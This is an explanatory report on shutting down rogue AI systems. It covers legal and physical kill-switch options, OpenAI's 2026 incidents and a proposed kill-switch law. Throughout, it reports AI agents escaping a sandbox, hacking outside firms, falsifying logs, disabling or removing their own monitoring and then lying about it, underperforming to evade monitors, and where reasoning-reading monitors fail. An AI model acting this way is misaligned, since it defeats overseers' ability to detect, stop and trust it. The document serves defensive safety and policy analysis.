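The white paper by Colgan and colleagues, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on October 28, 2026, examines what US authorities could do if the operator did not stop the system. It treats cutting grid power as the last of six steps because it is the least precise and most costly. The first five are detecting the problem, voluntarily disconnecting the system from networks and revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data center, and compelling network companies to cut it off.

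The paper's main scenario involves a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. It sets aside threats to civilization, in which officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center, which many companies share. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees.

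The earlier steps all fail. The agent gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them to revoke. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the adapted version or the machines it runs on.

Colgan and colleagues give four general reasons why such steps might fail: a developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, attackers or the AI itself may have compromised its systems, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. They warn that a capable system could deliberately cause all four, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown. Such deception would be a common-mode failure, affecting every step that relies on those people.

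The paper identifies five ways a power shutdown can fail, including difficulty locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. A new law would not remove the physical obstacles. Sites that can run a model are smaller and harder to spot than those needed to train one, so investigators have to find the right building among many. They also have to stop the backup generators. If the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, the power cut comes too late. Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can do this from their scenario, though they think some already can.

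Legal obstacles would remain even if everyone knew the data center's address. A court could order an unwilling operator to shut down, but getting the order would take time. To block every network path, authorities would need many private companies to act, under laws that are untested, poorly suited to the task, or both. The paper concludes that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback.

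A court order to the data center operator would also cut power from the generators, because the operator's staff can switch off everything inside the building. An order to the utility would leave the generators running. In a shared building, the operator can also turn off just one customer's racks, while a utility would cut off every tenant, perhaps including some of the hospitals under attack.

Nobody has tested these legal routes on an escaped AI system, so the finding that officials could not act fast enough is based on an analysis of existing powers. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day in urgent cases, but in the paper's scenario the agent also works unnoticed for weeks, so faster courts would shorten only part of the delay. Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do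 it.

### Ten days at OpenAI

A company that wants to stop its own model faces none of these legal problems. In July 2026, OpenAI still took ten days from the first alert to shut down the last known version of its model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the internal package service. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after it began investigating. Early on July 20, according to OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, shut down six groups of containers, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, the company blocked the test from running anywhere.

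By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

OpenAI doesn't say how long each step took or why. The sequence suggests that stopping a known run was quick and that finding every version of the model took most of the time. A laboratory saves many checkpoints while it trains a model, and different teams may run them in separate experiments or build new models from them. A rarely used version can be missing from every team's list.

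Staff also knew less about the scope of the problem before July 20, so ending one test probably seemed like enough. The July 19 alert showed no link to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days before the alert, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

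Switching off the whole research cluster on July 19 would have stopped every model in it within minutes, including any that staff had forgotten. It would also have halted much unrelated research and erased evidence held in memory. The accounts and files that the agents had left in storage would still have been there when the machines restarted. OpenAI had to wipe compromised machines and begin rebuilding the cluster in any case.

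The steps OpenAI took required responders to have working administrator accounts in a cluster where agents had also gained administrator control. A hardwired switch would have avoided this weakness because a person can use it without a password. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, describes as science fiction a rogue AI that changes its servers' passwords and locks out the people trying to stop it. OpenAI does not report that its agents tried this, but their access might have allowed them to lock out at least some staff.

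To remove some of the human delay, OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), and its system includes an AI monitor that reads the written reasoning of other AI models. This could cut the response time from hours to seconds. But the shutdown would then depend on one model correctly assessing another, and Anthropic's tests showed that a monitor reading a model's reasoning can treat a false belief stated there as true. An automatic system also needs a complete list of what to shut down, which OpenAI did not have on July 23.

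### Copies beyond the operator's sites

Software that an agent leaves on other people's computers can keep running after the agent's own site loses power. In July, agents left an ordinary program on Hugging Face machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had lost power, that program would have kept running, but the agents could no longer have sent it commands. If an agent instead left a copy of the model's weights on enough chips to run them, that copy could go on making its own decisions after the original site lost power.

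In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considered an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He examined three responses that might have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly on its own. He left out power cuts to data centers because they are local.

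The first response is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy from a nuclear weapon exploded in space that creates high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per meter, the pulse would put about 500 volts across one centimeter of wire, which can destroy small electronic parts. But a metal-sided building without windows weakens the field about tenfold, so the same wire inside would pick up only about 50 volts. Data centers may have similar protection, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

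The area is also a problem. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

The nuclear detonations would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers could mistake the first one for the start of a war. The pulses could also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI restored itself from backups. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that something like cutting power to a group of data centers would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets.

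The second response is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. The United States might be able to disable the domain name system, which translates readable addresses into numerical ones. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top level of the system, and nine of those organizations are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. Even then, a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly, since the system exists mainly for people's convenience.

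Interfering with the routes between networks would require control of most of the world's largest network companies, many of them outside the United States. Physical disconnection would be even slower. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, by one count, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the rest could still travel by other paths, including satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every infected computer without using the internet to coordinate.

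The third response is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. One type would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options. They could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control. The defense would also depend on what the second AI had learned to do.

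*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from a RAND exercise that simulated four meetings of the US National Security Council about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They also wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. These are opinions about an invented crisis, but they suggest officials could lose time working out whose computers to switch off.

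No known incident has come close to the situation in either RAND study. Vermeer thinks local action could be enough for the incidents so far. He calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" in Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, and says, "You literally unplug a cable." The difficulty rises steeply with the number of places where a model can run, so a power cut is most useful before any copy of the model exists outside the building.

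### What would a kill-switch law require?

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

The bill would require a company to have the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the whole system down. Despite its name, the bill does not mention breakers, batteries or chips. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a model, reduce its computing power or disable one of its capabilities.

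If the department determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could order the company to take any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, possibly with an on-site inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. This would remove some of the legal delay that Colgan and colleagues describe, at least for companies the law covers.

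The bill would not cover many operators, because it applies only to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, and to models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. The mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario would probably earn too little. The developer that licensed the model to the firm might be covered, but it couldn't shut down an agent on machines it doesn't control.

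The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Lawyers could argue that the exception ended when the agents reached another company's systems, but the bill includes no such limit. The main model was also an internal prototype, while the bill defines a covered company as one that makes its technology available to others. The bill would let the department revise the definitions of covered companies and models every year, but not the definition of an incident.

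Lieu nevertheless cites such attacks to explain why the bill is urgent. In an August 2026 item on his website, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, he says that advanced models are already hacking other companies without authorization. An explicit rule for tests that affect outside systems would help the bill address these attacks.

A common objection is that powerful AI systems run across many computers. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but there is "no single plug to pull". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the idea of a single switch is reductive for so many connected technologies. The bill partly answers this objection because it requires a result and lets the company choose the method. A company could meet the requirement with many separate controls, but OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint shows that it would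 also need an accurate inventory.

A sudden stop could also hurt people who depend on the model. If a hospital's scheduling or a utility's fault detection ran on it, shutting it down might cause some of the harm that the order was meant to prevent. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School describes a kill switch as a set of actions that stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system, and he thinks companies have to settle their policies in advance. Rep. Ted Lieu's office defends the bill on similar grounds, saying that its graduated approach would match the government's response to the severity of the incident. The department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it could require moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Moving to an earlier version would work only if that version didn't have the same fault.

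A shutdown system may itself become a target, as Nvidia's security chief has argued about switches in chips. A criminal or a hostile state that got into it could disable services that millions of people use. The risk depends on who can operate the switch remotely. Under the bill as written, the government sends an order to the company and the company's staff carry it out, so the bill doesn't require a new channel into every data center. Administrators at these companies can already stop a model, so intruders have reason to steal their credentials even now. A button that someone has to press in person is much harder to attack from abroad, but an operator with dozens of sites would need trained people at all of them.

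Companies may be reluctant to use a switch they already have because a shutdown would cost them money. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", even where a switch is easy to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and helps competitors. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* also argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. OpenAI did shut down its research model, but that model had no paying customers.

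The bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models would take in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than shutting down. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to intervene, which would bring back some of the delay.

Supporters also expect the requirement to help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in the sponsors' announcement. The comparison holds if customers and regulators trust the shutdown capability, and that trust requires someone to test it under load. The bill requires companies to maintain the capability but not to run regular drills, though the department could add drills in its rules.

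The bill was still in committee on September 15, 2026, according to Hall. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

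## What do physical limits still depend on?

A law can require a company to keep a working shutdown switch, but the switch does nothing until someone notices a problem and decides to use it. If noticing the problem relies on what the model writes, or on a monitor with similar training, the switch depends partly on model behavior. AI-written code, shared management systems and the people who grant exceptions can create the same kind of dependence.

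### The trigger

Some limits are always in effect. A missing cable blocks data whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and a slow link between pods of chips hinders every large training run. An expiring license works almost the same way, because the chip stops unless someone renews it. Circuit breakers, emergency power-off buttons and software that ends a run take effect only after a decision to use them.

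On June 27, 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning inside its research environment. According to OpenAI, responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Two days later, agents were running their own code on the service.

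OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so the scanning may have looked like ordinary work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert among several that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Stopping that run would have ended the agents' control of the service about a week sooner, and it might have led the leaders responsible for incident response to ask what the message board was for. It would not necessarily have prevented the attack, which came from later runs and a different flaw.

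In June, detection worked but the decision failed. On September 20, the stop mechanism failed after an agent in a training run got around a filter and reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

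OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building a system to end a test when nobody answers the alert. Both changes make stopping the default, as an expiring license does. OpenAI argues elsewhere that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

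Stopping at every alert disrupts a lot of harmless work if most alerts are false. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million agent actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches nearly all 10 and wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, staff receive about 1,000 false alerts and 10 real ones. A team that stops work at every alert will do so needlessly about 99 times in 100, but a team that learns from this to let runs continue will sooner or later ignore a real alert. A missing cable avoids this trade-off because it does not depend on how staff respond to alerts.

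### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

OpenAI's expanded monitoring has several layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents investigate suspicious cases. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

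This is a good result for detection, though OpenAI again had the benefit of hindsight. Thirty hours of warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June 27 alert made no difference even though it came with two weeks to spare.

The reviewing models may also share blind spots with the agents they monitor. For example, OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4, another of its models, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

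Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. The Stack reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, often writes shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes almost none. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, however, much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring. In some of these tests, it avoided detection by underperforming on purpose.

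OpenAI also tracks how often its models reason about being graded or monitored, but it counts only reasoning that a model writes down (OpenAI, 2026), so it would miss any unwritten thoughts about a monitor. The Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats monitoring mainly as a way to see misbehavior and says there is "no substitute" for the model's underlying alignment in a large public release.

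Other kinds of detection rely less on the model. The June 27 alert and the July 19 alert that led OpenAI to its agents both came from a conventional security tool that monitored network and cloud account activity. OpenAI is adding sensors on individual computers, checks on the volume of outgoing data, and tripwires (decoys that no legitimate program has reason to access). An agent can try to avoid these measures, but it cannot change a byte count through persuasion.

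### AI-written safeguards

A limit that needs no trigger may still contain code, and AI now writes much of the code at the companies that would have to build these limits. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google says AI writes 75 percent of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much of the code belongs to safeguards or how carefully people reviewed it.

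An AI system has already proposed changes to the kinds of equipment that physical limits use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automated tests select the best, had improved the scheduler that assigns work across Google's data centers. A scheduler is where an operator would most easily enforce a compute cap. AlphaEvolve had also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to include that change in a future AI chip. Neither change was a safeguard, and engineers could check both against a clear standard.

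In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents weakened safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. The agent had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's connection to a monitor because the example it was copying had none.

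The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* identifies the second agent as Astra. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitoring, it said no. Asking an AI whether a safeguard it wrote is intact is therefore a poor test. Comparing the old and new code would have exposed the change, whatever the agent said.

Both agents considered whether to keep the monitoring and then read routine instructions as permission to weaken it. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" for this yet and is checking whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. The two cases show that AI-written changes can remove a safeguard during ordinary work, but they don't show that the agents planned to escape.

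Starting on July 9, agents in OpenAI's tests put their own software into the package service under the name of a trusted program, to try to get one of the test's target machines to load it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. The agents were tampering with a service they had broken into, so the incident is weak evidence about code that a company asks an AI to write, but it shows that agents may try to reach a machine through the software it trusts.

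There is no known case of an AI deliberately hiding a weakness in a firewall, in firmware or in a chip design. The concern is an inference from these smaller cases, and how serious it is depends on what the AI writes:

- *Firewall rules* are short, and a tester can check them from outside by trying forbidden connections. The likeliest fault is a rule that an AI loosened to make some program work.
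- *Firmware* is longer, and its flaws may appear only under rare conditions. Reading it may not be enough either. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine instructions, could insert a back door that appeared nowhere in the code.
- *Chip designs* are the hardest to check and impossible to patch once a factory has made the chip. A flaw in a licensing circuit would be in every chip of that design.

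Neither a missing cable nor the optical link in a data diode uses code that an AI could write, but the computers on each side of the link do.

A company could let AI write most of its software and still have people write the code for its safeguards. A firewall's rules and the code that ends a run might come to a few thousand lines in a company with many millions, so this would slow development only slightly. It would be harder to find all the code that affects the safeguards. The agent that silenced the alerts was making a repair, and nobody had asked it to work on a safeguard.

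### Shared management

Staff rarely touch the machines they run, and instead use administrator accounts, remote consoles, and systems that install updates on thousands of computers. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a separate computer that lets staff restart the server or replace its firmware from another building. Battery systems and circuit breakers often have network connections too. Whoever controls these tools may be able to change several limits at once.

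These tools have had serious weaknesses. In 2022 US agencies warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected backup power units, often through unchanged default passwords. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed a flaw in widely used management-controller software as under active attack. The flaw let an intruder skip the login.

Accidents at OpenAI show how much one management system can affect. On June 10, 2025, a routine daily operating system update restarted a network program on many of its servers. OpenAI later explained that the restart conflicted with other software and removed the servers' network routes, which cut them off. About 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, and full recovery took until the afternoon. On March 4, 2026, a scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued actions at once and reduced the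 capacity of several models for about half an hour, according to OpenAI (2026).

In both cases the fault removed capacity, which is safer for containment than adding it. But a system that can mistakenly delete routes on many servers can presumably also add them, and an intruder who controlled the system could use it to do so.

In October 2021, a command issued during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centers from each other after a faulty tool failed to block it. Engineers could not repair the damage remotely because their own tools relied on the failed network. The company had to send people into the data centers, where physical security slowed them down, and its services were offline for about six hours.

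A company that cuts its network to contain an AI system could leave the agents running inside while its staff can't reach the software that would stop them. Containment therefore depends on the order of the steps and on having another way to reach that software without using the same network.

The agents at OpenAI had begun to reach this level of control by July 19. Besides the credentials for the monitoring tool, they obtained access tokens for the service that manages the company's cloud accounts and for the system that automatically builds and installs software in the research environment. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself".

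Separate accounts for the power system, the network and the servers would keep one stolen password from opening all three.

### Exceptions and pressure

People can weaken even a well-designed limit. The consultant's line at Davis-Besse and the package service at OpenAI both began as sensible ways to get work done. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether an AI system needs each resource for its task, listing everything the resource would let it do, and granting only the permissions the task requires. They also expect economic and strategic pressure for wider access to grow, because wider access lets a system do more and so makes it more valuable.

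A company could give every exception an owner and an end date, so that the connection closes unless someone argues for keeping it. This would also produce a list of open connections.

Pressure also affects the decision to stop, although companies sometimes stop despite it. After the September 20 incident, OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and TechSpot reports that the model involved will not resume training. But that decision is easier for senior leaders than for an on-call engineer, who may have to explain why they stopped an expensive run for a false alarm. A written rule such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit gives the engineer some protection.

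### Can a model talk people out of a limit?

A model that can exchange messages with staff might also persuade them to grant an exception or leave it running. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mainly from the University of Oxford and AISI, compared how persuasive current models and skilled people are. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

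In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, then rated the statement again. Participants did not know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for a group of ordinary online workers, who could earn a £10 bonus.

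| Human persuaders | How much further the AI moved opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

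In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

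Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading does little to protect shutdown decisions, because someone who has 30 minutes to decide whether to stop a run can make a harmful choice long before the effect wears off.

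The conditions in these experiments differ considerably from those in a control room. The participants were strangers with little at stake, and nobody had trained them to distrust their partner. An operator would know that the messages came from an AI, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Asking an engineer to open a network connection also differs from asking a member of the public to change their opinion on a policy. The study is more useful as evidence that AI can persuade people than as an estimate of how often persuasion would defeat a safeguard.

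Staff could allow an agent to request access only through a short form, which would remove much of the advantage it gets from writing at volume. But the slowed AI was still about as persuasive as a champion debater, so it would be safer for someone who never exchanges messages with the agent to decide, using records it cannot write.

### What each kind of limit needs

| Limit | Trigger | Authorship | Shared management | People |
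|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | None for an air gap; an alert and a decision to close an open connection | Firewall and proxy rules that someone other than their author has tested | Gateway accounts that code inside the cluster cannot reach | Staff who record every connection and control what others carry in |
| Compute cap | None for slow wiring; an accurate count of use for a budget | Scheduler and metering code that counts correctly | Scheduler accounts separate from those that agents use | Someone who checks a task before extending its budget |
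| Hardware-enabled mechanism | None for a license to expire; evidence of misuse to refuse the next one | Circuits and firmware without hidden flaws | Signing keys and update servers outside the operator's cluster | Key holders who will refuse a renewal |
| Cutting the electricity | Detection, a decision and the location of the hardware | Nothing for a hardwired switch; sound software for a remote breaker | Controls for the grid supply and backup power that do not share the servers' accounts | A trained person on site with authority to act |

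Every limit in the table depends on at least one thing that a model's behavior could affect. A limit can still be worth having, as long as its dependencies differ from those of the other safeguards.

Take the earlier example of two layers that each fail once in 100 attempts for unrelated reasons, and suppose that both also fail whenever an intruder obtains one shared administrator account, which happens once in 1,000 attempts. If *s* is the chance of losing the shared account and *a* and *b* are the layers' own failure rates, then

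chance that both fail = s + (1 − s) × a × b.

This comes to about 1 in 910, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the layers shared nothing. Making each layer ten times more reliable would lower the risk only to about 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared account. Giving each layer its own account would lower it far more and would probably cost less.

A power switch that acts only on an AI monitor's signal adds little protection if the monitor misses the problem. A slow outgoing link complements the monitor better because it limits the theft of model weights even when the monitor detects nothing.

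### Testing for independence

A drill tests the whole chain, from the first alert to the moment the chips stop. Staff can hold one at night without warning, time each step, and confirm that the run ended. The failed shutdown of September 20 is the kind of fault a drill could find in advance. ilert's *Postmortem Library* similarly concludes from a July 2026 failure in OpenAI's identity system that backup capacity helps only if someone has tested it under full load.

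A few successful drills prove little about reliability. If a shutdown works in all of *n* independent drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, or about 10 percent after 30 drills. A team that held a drill every three months would need seven and a half years to complete 30. It would learn more by changing the conditions each time, for instance by switching off the AI monitor, locking the usual administrator account or disconnecting the management network, because a failure would then reveal something the limit depends on.

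Adversarial tests go further by having someone try to defeat the limit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA recommended such tests before operators put a control into use, in voluntary guidance published on October 16, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. They also advised sending any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. Testers can start with what an intruder might already have, such as a stolen password or control of one server, and see which limits still hold. That way, they don't have to guess how the intruder would get in.

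The people who test a limit should not be the ones who built it or who lose money when it halts work. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how hard this independence is to arrange. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future also influenced some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

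METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether the developer's planned fixes would address them. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Testing a physical limit can be much quicker. An outside engineer can check whether a switch cuts the power without reading a thousand transcripts, but needs permission to press it while the chips are running.
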